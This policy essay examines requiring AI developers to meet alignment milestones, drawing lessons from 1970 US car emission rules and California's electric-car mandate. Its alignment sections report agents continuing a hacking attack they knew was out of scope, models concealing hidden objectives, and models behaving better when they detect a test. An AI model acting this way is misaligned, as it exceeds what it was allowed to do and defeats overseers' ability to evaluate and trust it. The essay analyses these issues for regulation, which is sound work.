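# Requiring AI developers to show progress on unsolved alignment problems

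## What it means to require progress on an unsolved problem

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when no one is checking. The problem arises because engineers build a large model by repeating a simple optimisation step with a vast amount of computing power, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The result, as Pachocki (2026) puts it in *An Alien Mind*, is "grown more than designed". Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. He compares studying these models to neuroscience, since researchers can explain small mechanisms inside them but not the behaviour of the whole.

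A progress obligation would legally require AI developers to show, by set dates, measurable progress on a problem that has no known solution. Regulators often ask firms to do things that are expensive or inconvenient, but asking for something that nobody yet knows how to do is more unusual. Whether it can work depends a good deal on what exactly is missing for a solution.

Some alignment failures are easy to see. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes the independent evaluator METR's findings on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued. One of them wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

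A model that hides its aim is a harder case. Suppose a developer trains a model to write software, and during training the model picks up a different aim, which is to get high marks from whoever grades its work, whether or not the software runs. If the model also conceals that aim, it is "scheming", a term that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) uses to mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Detecting hidden objectives is only one part of alignment, but it is concrete enough to show what a law could and could not require.

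It also avoids an argument about whose values count. Pachocki separates goal alignment (whether the system tries to do its task) from value alignment (whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict). Großmann objects that human values vary, clash and change, so almost any bad result can be called misalignment afterwards. His remedy, which a legal duty would also have to adopt, is to fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges conduct by what people could have known at the time.

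### Two gaps: no method and no test

Nobody knows a training method that will work for systems much more capable than today's. Pachocki describes two kinds of method now in use. In the first, developers score a model's actions against a written specification, usually with another AI as judge, and reward the good ones. This works well on average but can fail in situations that training did not cover. In the second, developers choose or write material for the model's first stage of training that steers it towards decent conduct. The effect tends not to last, because after enough later training on very hard goals, a model can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to permit whatever reaches the goal. Pachocki writes that developers have no "satisfactory theory of generalization", meaning an account of how a model will apply what it has learned in new situations. An honest version of the software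 model and one that conceals its aim could earn the same rewards, so developers cannot tell them apart by rewards alone.

Some researchers think the difficulty is overstated. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from early 2026, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The optimists are right that models absorb a lot about human values from human writing, and that they have improved gradually enough for developers to fail, learn and try again. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the gradual improvement but said the field was still working "on easy mode", since models were not yet really superhuman.

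That condition is already ceasing to hold. By September 2026 Pachocki was writing that machine intelligence was starting to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also reported that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so methods do improve. The optimists may be right, but their confidence depends on getting another chance to fix things each time, not on a method that anyone can show will keep working.

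The other gap concerns tests. A developer that found a way to rid its models of hidden objectives would still have to prove that it worked. The direct test would be to put the model where it could do serious harm and watch, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can do that safely. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings, and experiments on models that they have deliberately made misbehave, and then have to judge how well the results apply to the real case. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this an evidence-of-absence problem, in which the developer must show that something will not happen across an unlimited range of situations, and no finite set of tests can cover them all.

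Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that no general procedure can decide whether a system with the full power of a programmable computer satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. For simple feed-forward networks the question is decidable but NP-hard, so in practice the worst cases quickly exceed what any available computer can solve. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achievable under restricted conditions. This matters for regulation because milestones are usually narrow.

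Models that notice a test make the proxies harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included an extra line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative, but Anthropic's own audits suggest something similar. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), internal readings in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggested that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure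 for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of which way those choices went.

Safety tests can make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Stating that the agent was under evaluation produced no significant change. Stating the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a test score is too high and adjust it downward.

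### What kinds of rule a regulator can write

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. Technology-based rules specify what a firm must do, performance-based rules specify the result it must reach, and management-based rules require it to plan.

A rule that prescribes a method might require developers to run a particular detector for hidden objectives before releasing a model. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such rules suit industries with similar firms and stable technology, which hardly describes AI. A more basic problem is that the regulator has no proven detector to require. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues describe the same difficulty in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* with watermarks, the hidden signatures meant to identify AI-written text. Many proposals rely on watermarks, but experts heavily dispute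 whether anyone can reliably watermark text.

A rule about results might prohibit developers from releasing any model that has a hidden objective. To enforce it, a regulator would have to measure the result, or at least, as Coglianese and Lazer allow, a proxy that tracks it well. There are many proxies for alignment, but nobody can yet show that any of them tracks hidden objectives well in a model that may detect the test.

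The remaining option is to require planning, which in theory seems very well suited to alignment. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest argument for such management-based rules where the regulator can neither measure the result nor settle on one method. Their examples include US meat plants, which must list the hazards at each stage of processing, pick the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point, and keep records. An AI developer could likewise be required to write down how a model might come to have a hidden objective and how the developer would look for one.

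However, the meat rule has two advantages that an alignment rule would lack. First, Coglianese and Lazer assume that the firm can work out how to reach the goal more easily than the government can. An AI developer knows more than its regulator, but not enough to work out how to reach the goal. Second, a meat inspector can detect a bad plan by testing a sample for bacteria, whereas a bad plan for finding hidden objectives could look fine for years. Even in pollution control, where outsiders can often measure what comes out of a plant, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judge such strategies useful but unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main tool.

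Technology-forcing rules set a standard that existing technology cannot meet, so that industry must invent a way to meet it. The classic example is the 1970 US car emission standards. Such a rule can work when no one yet knows how to meet the standard, but only if officials can test whether it has been met, as they could by measuring exhaust.

A progress obligation is an attempt to regulate when both are missing. Nobody could tell whether a company had a solution, so instead of demanding one by a certain date, the regulator demands intermediate results that people can check, on the theory that these lead towards a solution. If the theory is wrong, a company could meet every requirement and end up no safer.

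### The parts of a progress obligation

An obligation to show progress on an unsolved problem needs five things: a goal, a milestone, evidence, a verifier and a backstop. For hidden objectives, the goal is that developers can find any hidden objective in their most capable models. This ability is what matters, but nobody can test it directly.

The milestone is an intermediate result with a deadline and a test. For example, one team might train a hidden objective into each of ten models, mix them with ten clean ones, and give all twenty to auditors, who must find eight of the ten by the end of next year with no more than one false alarm. The advantage of this planted-flaw test is that the first team knows the right answers. However, ten models are too few to support much of a claim, because finding eight of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 49% and 94% (a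 95% Wilson interval). More fundamentally, the score is a surrogate measure, something measurable now that stands in for an outcome nobody can measure yet. Planted objectives may be easier to find than objectives that arise by accident.

The company must hand over the models, the auditors' working records, and the results of every attempt, including the failures, as evidence. If it could leave out the failures, it could run the exercise five times and report only the best result.

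Someone other than the developer then has to check the claimed progress, and such checks are rare in alignment research. Navaie sampled ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. The study was a small pilot with a single coder, but even its margin of error puts the true share of papers citing such checks below 28%. Outside checking has begun on a small scale. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week arrangement in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

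The last part is the backstop, a consequence that applies automatically if the company misses the milestone. It might be a fine, or a ban on training a more capable model until the auditors succeed. If officials must first decide whether to punish the company, it has a strong incentive to focus on persuading them not to.

A regulator also has to decide what counts as progress, and the options range from measures that are easy to count to ones that are more meaningful but harder to count.

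| Measure | For hidden objectives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, computing power and staff for detection research | Whether the research found anything |
| Activities | Audits of models before release | Whether those audits could have caught a hidden objective |
| Outputs | A new detection tool or a paper | Whether the tool works on the newest model |
| Outcomes | Fewer hidden objectives, or auditors who catch more of them | Whether success in tests carries over to real use |

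(Coglianese and Lazer use "outputs" for effects on society, which count as outcomes here.) Inputs are easy to verify. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the announcement of a new alignment research organisation, mentions a £30m Alignment Project in Britain. Any accountant could confirm a figure like that without knowing whether the money had made any model safer.

Outcomes come closest to the goal but are the easiest to misread. If auditors report fewer hidden objectives, models may have improved, or they may have become better at hiding them. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* cites studies in which safety benchmarks correlate heavily with general capability, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one. Results may also not carry over to new models. A tool that catches eight planted objectives in this year's model may catch only three in the next. Pachocki concedes that progress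 in alignment may not sufficiently outstrip progress in intelligence. If it does not, a developer could meet every milestone on the list while its alignment methods fall behind its models' capabilities.

### Too weak or too strict

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) states, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." Regulators face the same limit, which pushes them toward two kinds of bad law.

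If the duty is weak, companies may do only the paperwork. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, which Coglianese and Lazer describe, required firms to draw up plans to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans, and it kept the plans from the public. A similar law for AI would produce a long annual document on hidden objectives and perhaps nothing else. The money at stake makes this more likely. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an argument by the governance researcher Schuett that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong incentives to comply only superficially.

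A strict duty has the opposite problem. If a law barred companies from training a stronger model until they proved that their present one has no hidden objectives, no company could comply, because there is no accepted test. The law would amount to a ban, and although some legislators may want that, they should know they are voting for it. To set a milestone between a lax duty and a strict one that is hard but reachable, a regulator must guess how difficult the remaining research is, and researchers disagree about that.

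Proposals for dealing with the dilemma fall into three broad groups. The lightest would have developers disclose what they have tried and found, with no legal consequences attached to the results. The second would make progress a condition of continuing. Pachocki, for example, wants today's company commitments to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. The third would halt development until someone has solved the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, takes this position, and Großmann quotes it as calling for a stop to AI development altogether.

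## The 1970 US car emission standards

In December 1970, the US Congress wrote new car emission standards into the Clean Air Act, in what became the best-known attempt to force an industry to invent something. Carmakers had about five years to cut three pollutants by roughly 90%, and nobody had shown that they could. The industry met none of the original deadlines, but it fitted catalytic converters to most new cars by the 1975 model year. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, reports that emissions per mile from new US vehicles have fallen by over 99% since the first standards in 1967.

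### Why Congress stopped waiting

Earlier rules required only what existing technology could achieve. In the 1950s, Los Angeles County's lawyers advised that the county could not require control devices until a satisfactory one was on the market (National Research Council, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006). Federal laws of 1965 and 1967 also tied emission limits to what was already feasible, which gave carmakers little reason to find anything better. In 1967 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare testified that the technology had tended to "meander along" until regulation gave it a pull (quoted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, D.C. Circuit, 1973).

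In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls. The companies settled through a consent decree, so no court decided whether they had conspired. According to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), carmakers used none of four devices that independent firms had developed during California's early efforts. Many of those firms left the field, saying that the state's process was too unreliable to justify further investment.

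The settlement barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this created an information vacuum just as officials had to judge what the industry could do. A regulator of AI could face the same trade-off, because companies that pool their alignment research could also agree to move slowly.

### What the Act required

The 1975 models had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the law allowed for 1970 models. The 1976 models had to emit at least 90% less nitrogen oxides than officials measured from 1971 cars. The resulting limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides, and cars had to stay within them for five years or 50,000 miles. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor in the Senate, said that industries would have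 to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

Congress let the companies choose the technology but required the test to be set early. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 180 days to publish the emission limits and the methods for measuring compliance. Carmakers could not sell a car without a certificate that the model conformed, and violations carried a fine of up to $10,000 per car, or $1 billion for every 100,000 cars.

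The Act also had what Senator Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". A manufacturer could ask the EPA to suspend a standard for one year, and the agency had 60 days to decide. Its Administrator could agree only if four conditions all held:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The industry had made all good faith efforts to meet the standard.
- The company had established that effective technology was not available, or not in time.
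- Neither an ongoing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that the technology was available.

A company granted a suspension still had to meet interim limits. The Administrator had to set these at the greatest degree of emission control that available technology could achieve, allowing for cost. The Academy reported twice a year to the EPA and Congress. The EPA had to give the Academy any information it needed and could make companies run tests for it.

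### Who had to prove what

In spring 1972 Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied for a suspension of the 1975 standards. The EPA gathered results from 500 test cars, 116 of them from companies that made catalysts and other control devices. Only one car had met the limits, and none had covered 50,000 miles.

In May the Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused all five requests. He had no finished car as evidence, so he relied on a prediction. The EPA took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a deterioration factor to estimate emissions at 50,000 miles. The choice of factor could determine whether a car passed. One Chrysler test car emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. At 50,000 miles it would emit 0.18 grams using the EPA's factor of 0.67, and pass easily, but 0.68 grams using the Academy's factor of 2.5, and fail.

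A factor below one means that a car gets cleaner with age. The EPA got a factor below one for Chrysler only after dropping some readings that it blamed on faults outside the converter, and it assumed that owners would replace the converter once. General Motors had mostly tested a different kind of catalyst, so the EPA calculated how a converter used mainly on Fords would change the exhaust of GM cars that had no converter.

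The Academy had reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". It added that the larger manufacturers might be able to comply if several conditions held, including low-lead fuel and replacement converters. Ruckelshaus considered the report consistent with his refusal.

The companies sued, and in 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The court put the first burden of proof on the companies because they held the data. They met that burden by showing that their cars fell short in actual tests. The EPA could answer with a prediction, but then it had to show that its method was reliable. The court found too many unexplained assumptions and no estimate of the likely error. It noted that the whole prediction rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

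Under this way of dividing the burden, a company that tries less hard may end up with a stronger case, because its own failures count as evidence that the task is impossible. The good-faith condition should have guarded against this, but Ruckelshaus expressly declined to rule on it. He did criticise carmakers for not working closely with their suppliers. An AI developer asking for more time on an alignment milestone would have the same advantage, and probably a larger one, because few outsiders could run the experiments.

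The court also compared the risks of wrongly refusing a delay and wrongly granting one. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that wrongly refusing was safer. If nobody could comply in 1975, the agency could relax the rule then, but it probably could not tighten a rule that companies had already relied on. The judges disagreed. They thought the government would never shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. They also pointed out that relaxing the rule late would hurt whichever company had done most to comply, which at the time looked like Ford. Another year of looser limits would do fairly little environmental harm, since 1974 models were already much cleaner than uncontrolled cars.

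That last step may not carry over to AI. If a regulator wrongly let a developer go ahead with a dangerous model, the harm might be large and irreversible, and Allen's argument would then look much stronger.

Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but wrote that he did not know enough to judge the EPA's statistics. He wanted the agency to open its methods to challenge and cross-examination before it decided, rather than leave judges to check the numbers afterwards.

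### Converters arrive and deadlines slip

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the suspension and set interim standards for 1975 models that were looser than the limits in the Act but still strict enough to require new equipment. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report that carmakers introduced the catalytic converter to meet the interim standards. The first converters passed exhaust over a bed containing platinum and similar metals, which turned hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and water. No 1974 model had a converter, but about 81% of 1975 models did, by the National Research Council's count.

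The standards for carmakers worked only because the EPA also regulated fuel suppliers. Lead in gasoline fouls catalytic converters, so the EPA had to issue a rule to make nearly lead-free fuel generally available by July 1974.

Nitrogen oxides were harder to control because they form at high combustion temperatures, and engineers in the 1960s had often raised those temperatures to burn off more hydrocarbons. This increased nitrogen oxide emissions, according to Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016). Carmakers eventually solved the problem with the three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants but works well only if the mix of air and fuel stays within a narrow range. Keeping it there required oxygen sensors and an onboard computer. The share of new models with three-way converters, fuel injection or both rose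 from under 5% in 1980 to 69% in 1981, when a tighter nitrogen oxide limit took effect.

That limit came six years after the first converters because the EPA and Congress kept postponing the deadlines. By 1977 they had postponed the final standards three times, to the 1978 model year, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977). In 1976 the industry backed a filibuster that killed a bill containing another delay, and as a result it faced a shutdown of its production lines late the next summer. The carmakers and the United Auto Workers lobbied hard for relief, and Congress granted it in August 1977. Congress also replaced the nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 with a limit of 1.0, keeping 0.4 only as a research objective with no legal force.

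| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 Act (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 (a limit of 1.0 applied from 1981) |

The 1994 date comes from Lee and colleagues, who report that amendments in 1990 required a further 60% cut in nitrogen oxides, which lowers the limit from 1.0 grams per mile to the original 0.4. Equitable Growth gives the new limit as 0.6, which is the limit for cars up to 100,000 miles, while 0.4 is the limit up to 50,000 miles.

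### Why it worked as well as it did

In 1970 the federal road safety regulator also ordered the same carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973, which everyone understood to mean airbags. General Motors sold only 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 before giving up. Chrysler made them standard on its domestic cars in 1988. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, conclude that converters succeeded and airbags stalled because of politics and how the agencies carried out the rules, not because of complexity or cost. Their earlier work, which Lee and colleagues summarise, stressed who could grant a delay. The safety regulator could postpone its own rule, but the EPA needed Congress for any delay beyond the short suspension, so carmakers found the emission standards harder to fight.

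General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, but Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect regulators to enforce the Act. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* quotes a passage that cites Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) for this suggestion. Chrysler's doubt would have been reasonable, since the judges themselves thought a shutdown was out of the question. Companies put converters on cars in 1975 to meet milder interim limits, which they could achieve with new equipment and which the government could plausibly enforce.

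Lee and colleagues object that the political explanation ignores how the technology was developed, including the work that carmakers and suppliers had to do together. They counted 2,108 US patents on emission controls and 6,357 on car safety between 1968 and 1998. Both kinds rose in the 1970s and 1990s, when regulatory pressure was high, and fell in the 1980s. This suggests that regulation stimulates research, but patents would make a poor milestone, because safety patents rose in the 1970s while airbags almost disappeared from the market.

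Rival suppliers also helped. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, credits the converter to Johnson Matthey, a newcomer to the car-parts business, and notes that it cost much less than carmakers had expected to spend on compliance. Such suppliers profit from a strict rule, and they can give a regulator evidence that does not come from the companies it regulates, as the catalyst makers did in 1972. Carmakers also had reason to watch each other. In an economic model by Puller, when a few large firms compete, each has an incentive to innovate to raise its rivals' costs, which offsets the temptation to hold new technology back. Frontier AI developers are rivals in much the same way, but alignment has no parts industry. Outside firms can test a model for faults, but none can yet sell a proven component that removes them.

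### Beating the test

The government could enforce the standards because it had a precise test, but carmakers could design cars to pass that test without running as cleanly on the road. To certify a model, a carmaker runs a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds and stops. Anyone who knows the sequence can tune an engine to run cleanly just for the test. The judges in 1973 had already worried about a milder version of this problem, because the EPA's predictions assumed careful maintenance that ordinary drivers might not pay for. Computer control made it much easier to exploit the difference between test results and emissions on the road. The electronics that manage combustion can also detect when the car is being tested and change the engine's behaviour accordingly. Regulators call such a feature a defeat device.

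In 1998 seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines settled with the US government over software that kept nitrogen oxides low during the federal test, then switched to a dirtier, fuel-saving setting in steady highway driving. The settlement covered about 1.3 million engines and included $83.4 million in penalties. Critics of the government replied that the engines had met the EPA's written requirements, if not their unwritten aim. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, in *Regulating by Litigation*, treat the case as an example of an agency making rules through lawsuits. Both sides have a point. A regulator that writes down only a test will have trouble punishing a company that does no more than pass it.

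Volkswagen's conduct was harder to defend. Its diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds, and overrode the nitrogen oxide controls the rest of the time. Equitable Growth describes this as a choice to put what the company thought its customers wanted ahead of the legal limits, since the controls reduced performance and mileage. In September 2015 the EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

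Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The company admitted to the software only after US regulators held back approval of its 2016 diesel models. The threat to withhold a certificate worked well against a single company, though it had seemed too drastic to use against the whole industry in the 1970s.

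### Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

Parts of the 1970 Act would transfer to AI fairly easily. A law could copy the interim limits, so that a developer that missed a milestone would still have to do the best that current methods allow. It could give an outside scientific body the same right to information that the Academy had. It could also withhold the power to grant long extensions from the agency that companies lobby most, which seems to be an important reason why converters and airbags turned out differently.

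The methods used to measure car emissions would not work for alignment. Exhaust could be measured from the start, and the test, though flawed, recorded the gases the law was meant to reduce. When the laboratory figures were false, a few researchers could expose them by measuring emissions outside the laboratory. A second alignment test may not help in the same way, because a model that detects the first test may also detect the second.

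Because regulators could measure emissions, they could also safely let companies choose their own method. Congress had hoped to push the industry towards new kinds of engine, but carmakers had billions of dollars invested in the old one and mostly added catalytic converters to it. This hardly mattered for air quality, which depends on what cars emit, whatever method a company uses. But an easy fix for alignment might suppress the signs of a hidden objective without removing the objective.

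Carmakers were also closer to a solution than Muskie's words suggest. The Department of Transportation traces the three-way converter to research by carmakers and chemical firms in the 1950s, and by 1972 one test car had met the 1975 limits, though only at low mileage. The National Research Council defines technology forcing to cover only technology that has already worked in experiments or pilot projects. By that definition, Congress ordered the industry to finish an invention and put it on sale. Alignment has no comparable test result for systems much more capable than today's.

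Hart lists twelve conditions that make an industry more likely to respond to regulation by innovating, and one of them is a promising technical route. He writes that companies that see no way to comply at a reasonable cost respond in other ways, as carmakers did when they spent a decade lobbying and suing over California's later zero-emission rule.

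## California rules that relied on technology not yet available

In September 1990, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to make 2% of their California sales zero-emission in the 1998 model year, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars, which no large carmaker was then selling in volume. In the same year, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the smoggiest regions, such as Los Angeles, base their clean-up plans partly on technology that did not yet exist. CARB reviewed its car rule every two years and could relax it, but the smog plans came with a binding promise to make up any shortfall by other means.

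### The battery panel of 1995

CARB staff later wrote in the *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Amendments to the Zero-Emission Vehicle Requirements* that the Board had been unsure in 1990 when the technology would be ready, what it would cost or whether people would buy it. The Board therefore asked for a progress review every two years and accepted that it might have to change the rule. It kept the quotas unchanged after the 1992 and 1994 reviews. The third review, in 1995, mattered more because carmakers were about to commit to producing their 1998 models.

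CARB's staff held seven public forums and heard over 200 statements, many contradictory. Carmakers presented market research that put demand for electric cars with 1998 technology below 1% of sales, while a study from the University of California, Davis found enough demand to meet both the 2% and the 5% quotas. One consultancy estimated the rule would cost California $20 billion by 2010. Another said each ton of pollution avoided might cost around $10,000 or save $2,000.

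To get a more neutral view of the technology, CARB paid for a panel of four battery experts, including Fritz Kalhammer of the Electric Power Research Institute and Akiya Kozawa, a retired researcher from the chemical company Union Carbide. The panel visited nine battery makers in the United States, Europe and Japan, asked eleven others for written information, and questioned the carmakers. It focused on advanced batteries, which could take a car more than 100 miles on a charge and last about five years.

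CARB's *Resolution 96-12* (1996) reproduces the panel's findings, of which these mattered most:

- Lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be ready for 1998, but carmakers believed that short range would keep sales below the quotas.
- Prototypes of advanced batteries had done well in laboratories and, in most cases, in vehicles. They still needed pilot production and road trials.
- Battery makers would build full-scale factories, typically for 10,000 to 40,000 battery packs a year, only after carmakers had committed to buying on that scale. Construction would then take about two years, and production might need up to two more to mature.
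- If nothing went wrong, electric cars with advanced batteries could be on sale in 2000 or 2001.
- Battery developers agreed unanimously that the California rule had substantially speeded up investment and progress.

The panel gave CARB a list of the steps between a prototype and a product, with a rough time for each. This was more useful than a yes or no because anyone could later see where the work had stalled. Nobody can yet write such a list for alignment, so a similar panel would have a much harder job.

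The panel's evidence on demand was weaker. It had investigated batteries, but for sales it reported what carmakers believed, and they had an obvious interest in ending the quotas. The developers who praised the rule also had an interest in it, since it created their market.

### The retreat of 1996

CARB's staff considered dropping the quotas, phasing them in more slowly, or suspending them for some years in return for commitments from carmakers. They rejected dropping them because almost everyone they consulted agreed that electric cars would have advanced more slowly without the rule. They rejected a slower phase-in partly because carmakers warned that disappointing early cars could "poison the well" for later ones. In March 1996 the Board cancelled the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% quota for 2003.

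In return, the seven carmakers accepted binding agreements to sell cleaner gasoline cars nationwide from 2001, three years before federal law could require them. They also agreed to keep funding battery research, report to CARB every year, and submit plans for reaching 10%. CARB's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB* adds that the carmakers would put up to 3,750 advanced electric cars on the road from 1998. A company that broke its agreement would owe damages, and CARB could reimpose the quotas on that company alone.

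This was a reasonable deal for air quality. CARB calculated that by 2010 the cleaner gasoline cars would have prevented as much smog-forming pollution as the cancelled quotas, although emissions would be higher in the first few years. The deal was less convincing as a way to get better batteries, because the panel had found that battery makers were waiting for large orders, and carmakers no longer had to place any before 2003. Even if all 3,750 demonstration cars had arrived in one year and used the same battery, supplying them would not have used the full capacity of the smallest factory the panel described.

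In June 2000, a second panel's report, *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000), estimated that leading developers had invested more than $500 million in the previous five years. Most of the roughly 1,400 cars with advanced batteries ran well, and battery makers could still have built enough factory capacity for the 2003 quota if they had committed to it in 2000. The main obstacle was cost. At the volumes needed for 2003, a nickel-metal hydride battery would cost a carmaker between $9,500 and $13,000 and give a typical car a range of only 75 to 100 miles. In the near term, advanced batteries would have to cost about $7,000 to $9,000 less for an electric car to match a gasoline car's lifetime cost. The panel thought a breakthrough unlikely for six to eight years.

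Some sponsors had also closed their battery programmes, in good part because they were losing confidence that a market would develop. It is hard to say how far the 1996 retreat contributed, because Anderman and colleagues mention the batteries' cost and performance, not the cancelled quotas. Still, investors who expect a review to relax a target have less reason to fund the research needed to meet it.

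### Credits, lawsuits and a return to high targets

CARB upheld the mandate after the second panel reported, but asked its staff to suggest changes because of concerns about supply, demand and cost. By then CARB had already begun to change what the quota required, as the main versions of the rule show.

| CARB's decision | What carmakers had to do |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Sell 2% zero-emission cars in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003 |
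| 1996 | Meet no quota before 2003, then 10% |
| 1998 | Reach 10% in 2003, partly with very clean cars that still had some exhaust emissions |
| 2001 | Sell 2% battery cars in 2003 and fill the rest with partial credits |
| 2003 | Sell hybrids and hydrogen fuel-cell cars in place of battery cars from 2005 |
| 2022 | Reach 35% in 2026 and 100% in 2035 |

From the start, a carmaker could buy credits from a rival or save up its own, and the 1996 changes rewarded better electric cars by giving extra credit for early cars with longer range. The partial credits of November 1998, the subject of *California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program* (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, 1999), went to cars with measurable exhaust emissions, so a carmaker could meet a zero-emission quota partly with cars that were not zero-emission. This may not have made the air any worse, but the percentage no longer measured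 progress on electric cars. A regulator would have the same problem if it let AI developers earn credit towards a milestone on hidden objectives by doing well on an easier safety measure.

In 2001 CARB halved the share of battery cars required for 2003, to 2% of sales. WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) interpreted the cut as an admission that batteries remained too expensive and too limited. Carmakers still sued in January 2002. CARB had offered credits for hybrids to make the rule easier to meet, but the carmakers argued that these credits amounted to regulating fuel economy, which federal law reserves to the national government. Automotive Fleet (2003) reports that General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and the US Justice Department won an injunction that year, and that CARB then proposed to let companies sell more hybrids and fuel-cell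 cars instead of battery cars.

The San Mateo Daily Journal reported at about this time that California had only a few thousand electric cars, most of which were expensive and could not travel 100 miles between charges. Some people therefore regard the mandate as a failure, while others think it started the modern electric car. There is good evidence for both views. The mandate missed its targets badly, but according to Anderman and colleagues, hybrid batteries benefited directly and substantially from the work on electric cars. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) suggests that the rule may also have prompted General Motors to build the EV1, its pioneering 1990s electric car.

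Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, first passed 10% of new sales in California around 2021, about 18 years after the original date. They used lithium-ion batteries, which in 2000 typically lasted two to four years and looked likely to cost more than the alternatives. Technical panels can describe the current state of a technology well and still be poor at predicting which version will succeed. The delay did limited damage because gasoline cars were becoming cleaner in the meantime.

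### The federal revocation

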